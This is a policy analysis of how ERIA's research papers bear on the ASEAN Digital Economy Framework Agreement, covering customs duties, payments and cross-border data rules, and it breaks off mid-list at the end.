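# ERIA's research for the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)

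## ERIA, the agreement and the routes from research to negotiators

The Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA) is an international organisation in Jakarta that carries out economic research for the region's governments and advises them on policy. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has eleven member states: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and, since October 2025, Timor-Leste. On 14 November 2026 ministers from all eleven signed the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a treaty that covers electronic trade documents, online payments, the movement of data between countries and artificial intelligence, among other subjects. ERIA began publishing papers on what the agreement should contain before the talks opened. It was one of several advisers and did not write the official preparatory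 study.

### What ERIA is

At the East Asia Summit in Singapore in November 2007, leaders of sixteen countries agreed to set up ERIA. The countries were the ten then in ASEAN plus Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, so six of the governments behind ERIA did not take part in the DEFA talks. ERIA's governing board, which has one member from each country plus ASEAN's secretary-general, first met in June 2008. By the end of that year ERIA had the legal status of an international organisation. Japan is the main funder. Other governments have contributed smaller sums; Australia, for instance, once announced a million Australian dollars for research on a sixteen-country trade bloc.

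Under its founding statement, ERIA must be an independent research institute and also keep close ties with policy-making, so that its research yields recommendations that ministers and leaders can use at their meetings. These two duties are sometimes in tension. ERIA reports to summits and ministerial meetings, works with the ASEAN Secretariat, runs a network of research institutes (one from each of the sixteen countries) and trains officials from Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam. Its board is another route to policymakers, as past members include the chief negotiator for regional trade agreements at Australia's foreign ministry and a Thai vice minister for commerce. Since 2023 ERIA has also had a digital centre, the Digital Innovation and Sustainable Economy Centre (E-DISC).

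These channels have produced results before, and governments have publicly acknowledged them. In October 2010 ASEAN's heads of government commended ERIA's contribution to the Master Plan on ASEAN Connectivity, and a month later the transport ministers thanked it for its work on the region's transport plan. Influence in ASEAN is documented roughly through acknowledgements like these, and they are a fair standard for judging the DEFA papers.

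ERIA's papers carry a disclaimer that the views in them are the authors' own, not those of the institute or its member governments, and some of the authors work elsewhere. In this report, "ERIA recommended" therefore means "a paper published by ERIA recommended".

### The agreement and the treaties around it

Each ASEAN country has its own rules on sending customer data abroad, accepting electronic documents and taking online payments, so a Singapore firm that sells in five of them has to satisfy five sets of rules. DEFA is meant to bring those rules closer together, as Yeo explained in *What is Asean's Defa, and what is in it for Singapore businesses?* (2026). The rules don't have to become identical, and much of the official language is about interoperability, the ability of different national systems or laws to work together.

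Cepeda reported in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026) that DEFA is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding treaty on the digital economy and replaces its 2019 e-commerce agreement. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, told reporters after the signing that the agreement lets countries that are ready for an initiative start on it while the others join later. He gave the example of a group of countries opening up data flows in chosen sectors, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security.

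Three older treaties come up constantly in the debate about DEFA, because some ASEAN members had already accepted digital rules in them.

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) has the strictest data rules. Eleven Pacific countries signed it in March 2018, including Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam. Its members must let firms move data across borders for business purposes. They may not require firms to store or process data inside the country as a condition of doing business there, a requirement known as data localisation. A government can depart from these rules for a legitimate public purpose, but another member can challenge the measure before a panel.

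The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), signed in November 2020, joins the ten countries then in ASEAN with Australia, China, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. On paper, its data rules resemble those of the CPTPP, but its exceptions let a government decide for itself whether a restriction is necessary (lawyers call this a self-judging exception). Its e-commerce chapter is also outside the treaty's system for settling disputes. A member can therefore require data to stay within its borders with little legal risk.

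Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in June 2020. It deals only with digital matters and covers more of them than an e-commerce chapter does. The additional topics include digital identity, electronic invoicing and artificial intelligence, where the commitments are often promises to cooperate. When the DEFA talks opened, Singapore had signed all three treaties and Laos only RCEP, so any common text had to suit both countries.

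### From roadmap to signature

In the Bandar Seri Begawan Roadmap of 2021, ASEAN's economic ministers committed to work towards the agreement. The table lists ERIA's main papers on the subject alongside the official steps.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Economic ministers adopt the Bandar Seri Begawan Roadmap |
| 2022 | ASEAN decides to bring the negotiations forward |
| April 2023 | ERIA paper |
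| 3 September 2023 | Ministers endorse the negotiating framework and launch the talks |
| July 2024 | ERIA paper |
| January, February, May and July 2025 | ERIA papers |
| 24 October 2025 | Ministers announce "substantial conclusion" after 14 rounds |
| 27–29 May 2026 | Senior officials settle the last open issues in Manila |
| 14 November 2026 | Ministers sign the agreement in Manila |
| 13 May 2027 | Entry into force, counting 180 days from signature |

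Negotiations continued after ASEAN (2025) announced their "substantial conclusion" in Kuala Lumpur. The negotiating committee held its eighteenth meeting on 9 March 2026, according to The Manila Times' *Asean digital economy agreement nears completion* (2026). That same month, a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that delegates were still negotiating several articles. In early May, ministers instructed their senior officials to resolve the remaining issues, and ASEAN (2026) announced on 30 May that they had done so.

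All six papers came out before October 2025, in time to affect the drafting, but only the first preceded the negotiating framework of September 2023, in which ministers set the list of subjects. (ERIA also published a book that year, *ASEAN's Digital Integration*, but it is mainly a history of the region's digital policies since 2000.) The later papers could influence what negotiators wrote on each subject, but they came too late to influence the choice of subjects unless negotiators added to the list, which the framework allowed.

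Reports differ on when the agreement takes effect. The headline of Cepeda's article gives a start "from early 2027", but the article cites a release from Singapore's trade ministry that puts entry into force 180 days after signing. Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, gives the same interval. Counting 180 days from 14 November 2026 gives 13 May 2027. The most likely explanation for the confusion is that Gan spoke of rolling out the first projects in early 2027, which is separate from the treaty's legal force. The Philippine official who spoke to BusinessWorld said that the text would go through domestic approval in the various countries, and that the Philippines would have to ratify it. Only the text can settle whether the agreement binds a country that has not finished this process by mid-May.

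### The official study and its two trillion dollars

Boston Consulting Group produced the preparatory study for the talks, with support from the Australian government. Accounts differ on who commissioned it. In their September 2023 statement, ASEAN's leaders credited the bloc's economic ministers (ASEAN, 2023), while critics of the agreement say it was Australia. Both accounts could be true if the ministers asked for the work and Australia helped to pay for it.

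The consultants spent eight months on the project. According to the public summary, Boston Consulting Group's *Study on the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* (2024), they held two workshops with officials from the member states and more than 20 sessions with ASEAN's specialist committees, surveyed over 2,000 small firms and more than 60 large ones, and compared the provisions of over 30 existing agreements. They proposed nine elements for the treaty.

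Those nine elements are the clearest trace that any adviser has left on DEFA. The negotiating framework that ASEAN (2023) published has nine as well, and they are the same nine with small changes of wording:

- digital trade
- cross-border e-commerce
- payments and electronic invoicing
- digital identity and authentication
- online safety and cybersecurity
- data flows and data protection
- competition policy
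- cooperation on emerging topics such as artificial intelligence
- the movement of skilled digital workers

The list of subjects in the officials' statement of May 2026 also closely follows the consultants' proposals. Some of the ideas may have come from the governments, since the consultants had worked through their proposals with the officials, but the study was part of the process from the beginning.

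It also supplied the figure that officials quote most, that the agreement could raise ASEAN's digital economy in 2030 from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. Boston Consulting Group put the digital economy at $300–400 billion in 2021 and expected existing market forces to increase it to $1–1.1 trillion by 2030. A "baseline" agreement, centred on cross-border trade, payments and cybersecurity, would raise the 2030 figure to $1.4–1.6 trillion, an increase of a little over 40% at the midpoints. Only a "North Star" agreement, with further cooperation on data, emerging technology and talent, would roughly double it, to $1.9–2 trillion.

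Officials have tended to drop the distinction. In May 2026 they were still writing that the digital economy could double by 2030 once the agreement was in place, without mentioning a lesser case. Nobody outside the governments can yet check which version the signed text resembles, but a treaty that lets countries join initiatives when they are ready may take a while to deliver the ambitious version. Entry into force in May 2027 leaves about three and a half years until the end of 2030.

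The consultants marked the figures as preliminary, and the totals depend heavily on what counts as digital. Boston Consulting Group included hardware, software and telecommunications, plus the gains that digital tools bring to other industries. A newer forecast from Google, Temasek and Bain & Company, which Singapore's ministry cited at the signing, puts the region's digital economy at $368 billion in 2026 and above $1 trillion only by 2035. The 2026 figure is about the same as Boston Consulting Group's figure for 2021, so the two forecasts are almost certainly measuring different things and their $1 trillion figures are not comparable. The newer forecast therefore does not refute the older one.

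### Other advisers, and the missing trace of ERIA

The World Economic Forum, the Geneva-based body best known for its Davos meetings, set up the *ASEAN Digital Economy Agreement Leadership (ASEAN DEAL) Project* specifically to support DEFA. According to the project's website, South Korea funded part of it through a cooperation fund with ASEAN, and the ASEAN Secretariat and member states took part. In September 2025 the Forum held a business dialogue with Malaysia's trade ministry alongside the economic ministers' meeting. The Forum has also described a route from its research to the negotiators, writing that its annual business surveys helped to inform them, though this is its own account of its influence.

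Business lobbies went further and drafted treaty language. In March 2025 the EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European multinationals in the region, issued 94 pages of suggested text. The council drew on DEPA, the CPTPP, RCEP and the e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization, and argued that borrowing from RCEP made sense because ASEAN's members had already accepted it.

There is no comparable documentary link between ERIA's research and the negotiators. The negotiating framework relies on the official study for its economic case. The leaders' statement of 2023 refers to the same study, and the officials' statement of May 2026 attributes its projections to unnamed "studies". None of the three documents mentions ERIA, and no public record has surfaced of a negotiator receiving or citing an ERIA paper.

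Little can be inferred from that silence, because official statements of this kind rarely list the research consulted. The framework left consultation with outsiders to be held "as appropriate", with no duty to publish who was consulted. ERIA has ASEAN's secretary-general on its board and has held workshops for officials in Laos and Cambodia, so it has plenty of ways to pass on a paper without leaving a record. Still, without such a record, no one can confidently claim that ERIA influenced the agreement. Where a recommendation from an ERIA paper matches a reported feature of the agreement, the negotiators may have taken it from ERIA, DEPA or the consultants, or arrived at it themselves.

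### The unpublished text

ERIA's advice is hard to compare with the treaty because the treaty's text is not public. Singapore's trade ministry had said on its website to expect the text at signing. It had not been published on 15 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 in *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), and no released version had been found by 6 December. The drafting is over, because President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines handed the signed agreement to ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, on 15 November, as Nuval reported in *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market* (2026).

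Any statement about what DEFA contains therefore rests on official summaries or press accounts, which give little detail. 蕃新聞 compared Philippine and Malaysian news agency reports of the Philippine trade secretary's speech at the signing. The subjects listed in the Philippine report included data protection, cybersecurity and consumer protection, while those in the Malaysian report included electronic payments and data flows. Both reports may be accurate, but neither gives the wording of any obligation.

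Civil society groups had complained about this for more than a year. On 23 October 2025, the day before ministers announced substantial conclusion, digital rights groups, labour organisations and consumer advocates sent a joint letter to the member states. They repeated their demands when negotiators met again in November. They asked governments to publish the negotiating mandate, the draft texts and each country's submissions, and disclose their dealings with industry and outside advisers, according to the Foundation for Media Alternatives' *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency and Public Engagement* (2025). They also asked for the full Boston Consulting Group study. Mohideen Abdul Kader of the Consumers' Association of Penang objected that a foreign government was paying for the economic modelling and that the public had seen only a slide deck.

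The complaint about the mandate is the weakest of these because ASEAN published its negotiating framework in 2023, although a fuller set of instructions may exist. The complaint about the study is stronger because the slide with the $2 trillion projection cites only its data suppliers and "BCG Analysis", which is not enough to reproduce the number. If governments had granted the request to disclose outside advisers, the disclosure would also have shown whether ERIA's papers reached the negotiators.

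No public reply from ASEAN to the letter is known. In September 2026, after the talks had ended and two months before the signing, civil society groups were again urging ASEAN to release the text, according to Liang's *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact* (2026). The day after the signing in Manila, labour groups criticised the lack of transparency and called for public consultations, the Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper, reported.

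## Digital trade rules and countries' readiness to adopt them

ERIA's first paper on the agreement, *Understanding the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Sefrina, 2023), is a six-page policy brief from April 2023. It mostly sets out a procedure for deciding what the treaty should contain, without offering draft articles, and then gives advice on helping the less prepared countries carry it out.

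### Three ways to choose the contents

Sefrina, an independent consultant, pointed out that ASEAN already had a number of digital plans and suggested taking stock of them so that the treaty would not repeat work under way. ERIA did much of this the same year, when Ikumo Isono and Hilmy Prilliadi reviewed more than 70 ASEAN agreements, plans and declarations for its 2023 book. They found that subjects other researchers had called new for ASEAN, such as electronic invoicing, digital identity and competition policy, already appeared in its framework documents. Those documents are not binding, so a treaty could add obligations rather than new topics. Isono and Prilliadi also thought ASEAN had produced too many of them in 2020 and 2021, and suggested merging their actions into a work plan for DEFA.

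To judge how much each country could take on, Sefrina turned to the ASEAN Digital Integration Index, which ASEAN produced in 2021 with support from USAID, the American development agency. It has six pillars:

- digital trade and logistics
- privacy and cybersecurity
- digital payments and identities
- digital skills and talent
- innovation and entrepreneurship
- institutional and infrastructure readiness

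ASEAN as a whole was at an early stage in the 2021 results. Singapore was the best prepared. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam came next, ahead of Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar on some of the pillars. Sefrina repeatedly used missing laws as an example of a gap, since a country without a data protection act will struggle to carry out a clause that assumes it has one. The index covers ten countries at a single point in time, four years before Timor-Leste joined, and Sefrina wanted it updated before anyone designed assistance around it. Isono and Prilliadi also asked for regular surveys. They wanted a separate survey of each country's laws and institutions as well, because the index mainly measures results.

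The remaining step was to compare treaties. Sefrina set the 2019 e-commerce agreement beside five others: the CPTPP, RCEP, DEPA and Singapore's digital economy agreements with Australia and the United Kingdom, which deal wholly with digital trade and cooperation. A clause missing from the 2019 agreement became a candidate for DEFA if it met either of these tests:

- most of the other agreements contain it, which in Sefrina's table means at least four of the five
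- DEPA and Singapore's agreements with Australia and the United Kingdom, the three newer ones, all contain it

The clauses that most treaties share show which rules have become normal, and the newer agreements add subjects that the CPTPP and RCEP do not cover, such as artificial intelligence, which was Sefrina's example. But Singapore is a party to all five treaties, so a clause can appear often because Singapore keeps asking for it. The index also ranks Singapore as the best prepared country, and Sefrina conceded that the others would find it hard to accept the same binding clauses.

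### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

Sefrina named three clauses that most of the other treaties share: a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, rules on spam, and equal treatment for foreign digital products. The duty ban is the easiest to trace to the signed agreement.

Electronic transmissions are, roughly, products such as software, films and music that a buyer receives online instead of on a disc. In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to charge customs duties on them, and they renewed this moratorium about every two years. A ban on these duties qualifies because most of the comparison treaties include one and the 2019 e-commerce agreement does not.

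A count of clauses scores the CPTPP and RCEP equally on these duties, but their commitments are quite different. *Rethinking ASEAN’s Approach to a Moratorium* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025), a later ERIA brief, compared them. The CPTPP bans the duties permanently and covers the content (the film itself) as well as its transmission. RCEP only commits members to continue their current practice of charging nothing, lets them adjust that practice in line with WTO decisions, and does not mention content.

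ASEAN's members were just as divided. Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam had accepted the permanent ban through the CPTPP. Indonesia wanted the moratorium to end and argued that it should not cover content. Since January 2023, Indonesia has set a customs duty of 0% on software and other digital goods, but importing companies must still file customs declarations. The paperwork would therefore already be in place if a government later wanted to charge a duty.

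The potential revenue losses look small. Mahusin and Prilliadi cited an estimate that a permanent ban could cost the region $304–532 million in revenue, depending on the tariff rates assumed. The OECD's *Deepening and broadening digital trade integration from DEFA to the WTO* put the potential loss at no more than about 0.1% of government revenue in the member states with data. Among those countries, only Cambodia would not recover the loss through value-added tax on growing online sales.

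Mahusin and Prilliadi recommended that DEFA keep duties on electronic transmissions at zero, define the term clearly, and provide for periodic reviews. Governments worried about revenue could collect value-added tax on digital services, which raised nearly $171 million for Thailand in ten months. Their advice was somewhat inconsistent, because they also left room for targeted tariffs in some sectors.

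A year later, the WTO moratorium on e-commerce tariffs lapsed. Ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 could not agree on an extension, which the conference chair attributed to lack of time, according to Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). The American government said in USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) that Brazil and Turkey blocked an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members had accepted. The moratorium had also lapsed in 1999 and returned two years later, the WTO's head told journalists, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals*.

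DEFA reportedly fills the gap within ASEAN. According to *ASEAN Concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* (2026), a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, the agreement bans import duties on digital transmissions much as the moratorium did, and Indonesia kept the right to require customs declarations for digital imports. techUK published the summary in June, before the agreement was signed and when its text was not public. No second source is known for the claim about Indonesia.

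If the summary is right, the outcome is close to what ERIA recommended in 2025, and Indonesia has kept its existing system. But the EU-ASEAN Business Council asked for duty-free transmissions that same month, so the match is not evidence of who persuaded whom. Much also depends on the definition that Mahusin and Prilliadi wanted, because if the signed text covers the transmission but not the content, Indonesia could comply with the ban and still tax the film. The ban presumably applies only between members, so it would not cover a film sent from Los Angeles.

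Sefrina's method identified a clause that has turned out to be useful, though not for the reason Sefrina gave. In 2023, a ban in DEFA would largely have repeated a WTO rule already in force. It is useful now because that rule has since collapsed, which no one could have predicted by comparing treaties.

### What counting clauses leaves out

Sefrina acknowledged that article titles give only a general direction and that the articles would need to be compared in detail. Most obviously, a count of articles doesn't show how binding each one is. The OECD scores agreements on 28 subjects, giving nothing for an absent commitment, half a point for a non-binding one and a full point for a binding one. The CPTPP gets 12.5 points and the agreement between Singapore and the United Kingdom gets 18.5. Digital identity, electronic payments and digital inclusion earn only half a point each in the latter,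 so a clause can appear in all of Singapore's newer agreements without creating much of an obligation.

Counting clauses also doesn't show whether they do any good. The OECD comes closer to measuring this by estimating how trade between countries has varied with the scores of the commitments between them. It estimates that extending the CPTPP's digital chapter to all ASEAN members would raise trade within the region by about 13%, and extending the Singapore–UK agreement would raise it by 16%. These figures are probably near the upper end. They assume that every government carries out everything it signs, and they leave out indirect effects such as stiffer competition in particular markets. The OECD also had to base its scenarios on older treaties because it didn't know what DEFA would contain. The estimates cover whole packages, so they don't separate the effect of the duty ban from that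 of the spam rule.

The OECD estimates that Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar would see some of the largest proportional gains, but they would probably find the rules hardest to put into practice. Sefrina's advice on assistance may matter more to them than which clauses pass the tests.

### Trade documents, payments and digital identity

Sefrina described two cross-border systems that provide better evidence of what works. One is the ASEAN Single Window, which carries trade documents between countries' national single windows. A national single window is an electronic entry point where traders file all the paperwork for an import or export. Exporters can use the regional system, for example, to send a certificate of origin, which proves where goods were made and so qualifies them for ASEAN's lower tariffs.

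The ASEAN Single Window took a long time to build. ERIA's book dates the idea to 2003 and the founding agreement to December 2005. Four countries began exchanging electronic certificates in January 2018, and all ten members had joined by the end of 2019, after Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam received help with their national systems.

Customs declarations came next. Cambodia, Myanmar and Singapore began exchanging them in December 2020, and Malaysia and Thailand joined the following March. This order makes it harder to justify using the readiness index to decide which countries go first. The index places Cambodia and Myanmar in its less prepared group, while Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam, which it rates higher, were not among the five. However, a country can join early without using the system fully. OECD's *Reforming the domestic regulatory environment affecting digital trade*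 identifies Cambodia, Myanmar, Brunei and Laos as the four countries most in need of further automation of trade documents.

DEFA may go further than the Single Window here. The OECD noted that when ministers announced substantial conclusion in 2025, the planned provisions included alignment with a United Nations model law on electronic transferable records. Countries that adopt this model law give electronic versions of documents such as bills of lading the same legal force as paper. The model law therefore covers documents that companies and banks exchange with each other, as well as those they file with customs.

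Payments are Sefrina's other case. In 2023 the national systems did not yet work together across the region, but Singapore's PayNow and Thailand's PromptPay already had a direct link. *The Two-Trillion-Dollar Question* (Rafitrandi and Setiawan, 2026) describes how such two-country links grew into a wider network. ASEAN's central banks adopted a common policy framework in 2019 that encouraged these links, and Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand signed a regional payment initiative in 2022. Indonesia's QR payment system now works with those of Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Cross-border QR payments across those three countries are still modest, totalling about $105 million by mid-2025 in a region whose digital economy is worth hundreds of billions.

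Central banks did all this without DEFA. Rafitrandi and Setiawan credit their leadership for the relatively smooth expansion and argue that other parts of the digital economy lack equally strong institutions. If they are right, a payments clause copied from another treaty would achieve little unless someone with authority over the payment systems took charge of it.

Digital identity is further behind. Isono and Prilliadi described it as a concept ASEAN had only begun to address. One practical project was a unique identification number for businesses across the region. Cepeda reported that Gan said after the signing that digital identities would help firms verify their trading partners, and named them as a possible first project under DEFA, alongside payments and electronic trade documents. All three build on programmes ASEAN already had, which is consistent with Sefrina's stocktaking. It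 is unclear from the public accounts whether any country must recognise digital identities issued by another.

### Grace periods and different speeds

Sefrina wanted ASEAN to set up a common framework as soon as possible, with grace periods for some countries and technical assistance, as in RCEP. With a grace period, every country accepts the rule when it joins the treaty, but the less prepared ones get a later deadline for complying. A country that has not changed its law by its deadline is in breach.

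Gan described a different rule from a grace period, under which ready countries start and the others join later. Gan mentioned no deadline for joining, and without one, a country could stay out indefinitely without breaking any promise. A treaty can use both, with grace periods for the common rules and voluntary timing for joint projects, but no known summary of DEFA mentions grace periods.

ASEAN's experience does not clearly favour either design. All members agreed to the Single Window, the slower ones received help, and it reached all ten countries after fourteen years. The payment links let willing pairs of countries start first, and within three years of the common framework five countries had signed up to a regional scheme. But in June 2026 Rafitrandi and Setiawan still described a network covering all of ASEAN as a prospect for the foreseeable future. The comparison is rough, since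 the Single Window also began with a pilot group and central banks have powers that customs offices lack. Still, it suggests that ASEAN is accepting less certainty that every country will take part in exchange for a faster start. That could be a bad trade-off for Cambodia and Laos, which have much to gain from taking part but may be slow to join.

Technical assistance would reduce that risk, but public accounts of the agreement give no budget for it. Domestic approval may also cause delays. Two days after the signing, Indonesia was still working towards ratification, according to Antara News' *Indonesia targets ASEAN digital market to boost MSME opportunities* (2026).

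### Institutions, inclusion and disputes

Sefrina advised ASEAN to strengthen its existing bodies rather than create a new one, and to use them to monitor how countries carry out the agreement. Isono and Prilliadi focused on the ASEAN Coordinating Committee on E-Commerce and Digital Economy. They wanted to add financial inclusion and the needs of rural areas, women and people with disabilities to its remit, because its responsibility for these was unclear. Gan said at the signing that officials were still working on implementation plans, so it is too early to judge whether ASEAN has followed this advice.

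ERIA's brief *Fostering Inclusive Growth in ASEAN's Digital Economy Through the DEFA* (18 February 2025) attributes the region's digital divide to uneven connectivity, expensive broadband and limited digital skills, among other causes. It recommends treaty provisions to widen access and improve digital literacy, and partnerships between governments and companies to reach people the market underserves.

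Existing treaties offer few commitments on digital inclusion for DEFA to copy. In the OECD's scoring, the CPTPP has none and the Singapore–UK agreement has a non-binding one. For DEFA, techUK mentioned specific provisions to encourage small firms to trade across borders, which would meet part of ERIA's concern. No similar report is known of provisions for rural communities or people with disabilities. A promise to cooperate might still help these groups if it came with money, but cheaper broadband depends mostly on domestic regulation and investment.

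Sefrina's final recommendation was a concise dispute settlement mechanism. The brief devotes one sentence to it and does not specify which clauses it should cover. No known public account of DEFA describes how members would settle disputes. DEFA is legally binding, but so are promises in RCEP's e-commerce chapter, and members cannot enforce those through RCEP's dispute system. If Indonesia began charging duty on software from Singapore, DEFA's rules on disputes would determine whether Singapore could bring a case or only complain.

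## Personal and business data crossing borders

Three of ERIA's six papers on DEFA deal with data, and most of their evidence comes from one legal comparison. *Current Status of ASEAN Data Governance and Its Implications* (Watanabe, Ogura and Oikawa, 2025) compares the data laws of the ten countries then in ASEAN and looks for differences that make it harder for a firm to work in several of them. Watanabe and Ogura work at Nomura Research Institute, a Japanese consultancy, and Oikawa works at ERIA. The paper covers business data, such as research results and supply chain records, as well as personal data, which most earlier studies had concentrated on.

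### Ten countries' data laws

As of January 2025, Watanabe and colleagues counted seven countries with comprehensive personal data laws in force, though they noted that Brunei had not yet implemented the law it had passed. The remaining countries protected personal data only in particular sectors. These gaps also affect firms elsewhere, because a country with a strict law may forbid them to send customer records to a country without one.

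The laws also differ on when a firm may use personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) accepts six grounds, including the person's consent and the need to fulfil a contract. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand recognise broadly the same grounds, but Myanmar recognises only consent. An online shop in Bangkok can use a customer's address to deliver a parcel without asking for consent, because the sale requires it, but would need consent from a customer covered by Myanmar's rules.

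People's rights over their data vary just as much. The only right in all the comprehensive laws is to see what data a firm holds about you. Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, for example, also let people have their data deleted. A firm that sends their records to a country without that right has to include it in its contract with the recipient.

Four countries had some form of data localisation. Watanabe and colleagues describe a Vietnamese decree that has required domestic and foreign online services to store user data in the country since October 2022. Laos has localisation rules for personal and business data, and bars non-personal data held by government agencies from leaving the country. The OECD's *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation* found that localisation measures in the region were becoming more numerous and more restrictive.

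All ten countries let public authorities obtain information from firms under certain conditions, and Watanabe and colleagues found none with explicit safeguards like those in the EU and the United States. In Indonesia, the communications ministry can request access to the systems and data of private operators, including foreign ones. Watanabe and colleagues worry that firms will see such powers as a threat similar to industrial espionage and stay away, but they cite no case of a government misusing these powers.

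### What the differences cost a firm

Vietnam is the paper's clearest example of a country that places several conditions on the same data transfer. Many data laws let firms send personal data to a country whose protection the government has recognised as equivalent to its own, a status called adequacy. According to Watanabe and colleagues, a firm in Vietnam must also get the customer's consent, keep the original data in Vietnam and obtain written approval from the data protection commission.

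A Thai retailer that wanted to keep its Hanoi customers' records on its servers in Bangkok would gain very little if Vietnam recognised Thai law as equivalent. It would still have to get every customer's consent, pay for storage in Vietnam and wait for an official's approval.

The conditions in this example resemble a 2021 draft decree more than the decree Vietnam issued in 2023, and Vietnam passed a new personal data law in June 2025. They show how ERIA describes the problem, but they are not a reliable guide to current law.

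A larger weakness is that Watanabe and colleagues argue from firms' compliance costs throughout but only compare legal texts. They did not survey firms or estimate what any rule costs, so a reader can't tell whether Myanmar's consent rule is a nuisance or a reason to avoid the country. Singapore FinTech Association's *Data Without Borders* (2025) comes a little closer to measuring these costs, with a survey of 109 fintechs and financial institutions. But those firms were reporting on their own business and have an obvious interest in lighter rules.

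Complying with ten laws almost certainly costs more than complying with one. How much more matters a great deal, because the extra cost has to be weighed against privacy and security.

### The repository and the hub

Watanabe and colleagues' first recommendation was a public repository of the region's data regulations, with a mechanism in DEFA to keep it up to date. A firm's staff now have to search the websites of several ministries in each country, often in languages they don't read. A repository would let them compare a new market's rules with those they already follow.

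Governments could also use it. If one country requires local storage of tax records and its neighbour collects the same taxes without such a rule, a side-by-side listing would help officials see the difference and give them something specific to discuss.

ERIA had proposed the repository before. *Future of Data Governance in Asia* (Oikawa, 2024) recommended that ASEAN and Japan build one together and reported that ERIA was already developing a prototype. ERIA prepared this brief for a session on 3 February 2024 with participants in the ASEAN digital ministers' meeting, which Singapore's Josephine Teo and Japan's Taro Kono co-chaired. The session is better evidence of access to ministers than exists for ERIA's other DEFA papers, but it is not a link to the negotiators, since the economic ministers were responsible for the DEFA talks.

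Keeping the entries correct is the hard part. Watanabe and colleagues considered three ways to do it: the operator does the research, governments submit their own laws, or outside experts such as local law firms do the work. Governments know their laws best but may not bother to report them, as the World Trade Organization has found with its rules on reporting subsidies. Watanabe and colleagues therefore preferred to have the operator or outside experts gather the information and governments check it. Their model was Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation that combines automated searches with staff checks and includes an entry for DEFA.

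ERIA made a mock-up called the ASEAN Data Governance Hub. In July 2025, ERIA's report *ASEAN Data Governance*, edited by Oikawa, again proposed the hub, to be run on the mixed model. More than two years after Oikawa mentioned the prototype, no working version of the hub or the repository appears to be public, and no known summary of DEFA mentions either.

This is odd, because the repository is the least controversial of the recommendations and the only one ERIA could carry out largely by itself. A treaty clause would help mainly by requiring governments to check their entries. Without those checks, a small firm that relied on an outdated page on Vietnam might break the law.

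### Minimum standards and limits on government access

The second recommendation was that DEFA set minimum standards for protecting personal data. Watanabe and colleagues wanted to base them on the OECD's privacy guidelines, which ASEAN had followed in a non-binding framework of 2016, rather than on the region's existing laws. DEFA could list the required elements, as DEPA does, and so turn principles that ASEAN's members had already accepted into obligations.

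ERIA's researchers deliberately set the standard below the GDPR. Provisions such as a duty to appoint a data protection officer or a right to take one's data to another provider would have to wait, because ASEAN's members did not agree on them. This was probably sensible in a negotiation that included countries without a comprehensive data protection law.

ERIA's proposal on government access is weak compared with the problem its research describes. It suggests following the 2023 amendment to the EU-Japan trade agreement, which refers to the OECD's principles on government access to personal data. In that clause, the parties only recognise that high standards of this kind contribute to trust. Similar wording in DEFA might encourage better laws, but it would not stop a ministry from demanding a company's files.

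The OECD principles apply only to personal data, so they would not cover the greatest worry, which was industrial espionage aimed at designs, formulas and other business secrets. Watanabe and colleagues left business data as a longer-term objective. By July 2025, ERIA was recommending that DEFA address government access to both personal and business data.

The agreement may include some form of minimum standard. PortCalls' *ASEAN finalizes agreement to unlock $2T digital economy* (2026), a trade press report published after the talks ended, stated that personal data protections "will be enforced across member states". It is unclear whether that means a list of required elements or only a duty to have some law. No known account of the agreement mentions limits on government access.

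### One storage rule under two treaties

In their third and most ambitious recommendation, Watanabe and colleagues wanted DEFA's rules on data transfers and localisation to meet the standard of the CPTPP rather than RCEP. The two treaties have similar rules, but they differ when a government invokes an exception.

RCEP's Article 12.14 and the CPTPP's Article 14.13 contain almost the same ban on governments requiring a firm to use or locate computing facilities in their territory as a condition of doing business there. For example, a country that ordered online retailers to keep their sales records on servers inside its borders, so that tax inspectors could reach them, would break both articles and have to defend the order under an exception.

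RCEP's exception is self-judging because it allows any measure that a government "considers necessary" to achieve a legitimate public policy objective. For example, a government may require local servers because it considers them necessary for collecting tax, which is a legitimate objective. Another member cannot overturn that requirement by arguing that remote access would work just as well for inspectors.

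RCEP's one limit is that the government may not apply its measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably, or that disguises a restriction on trade. An order that covered only foreign retailers might fail that test. But the complaining country could not take the case to a panel, because RCEP's dispute system does not cover the e-commerce chapter. And if the government says it considers the order necessary for its essential security, other members may not dispute it at all.

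The CPTPP leaves out the words "it considers necessary". To keep its order, the government would have to show that:

- the order serves a legitimate public policy objective
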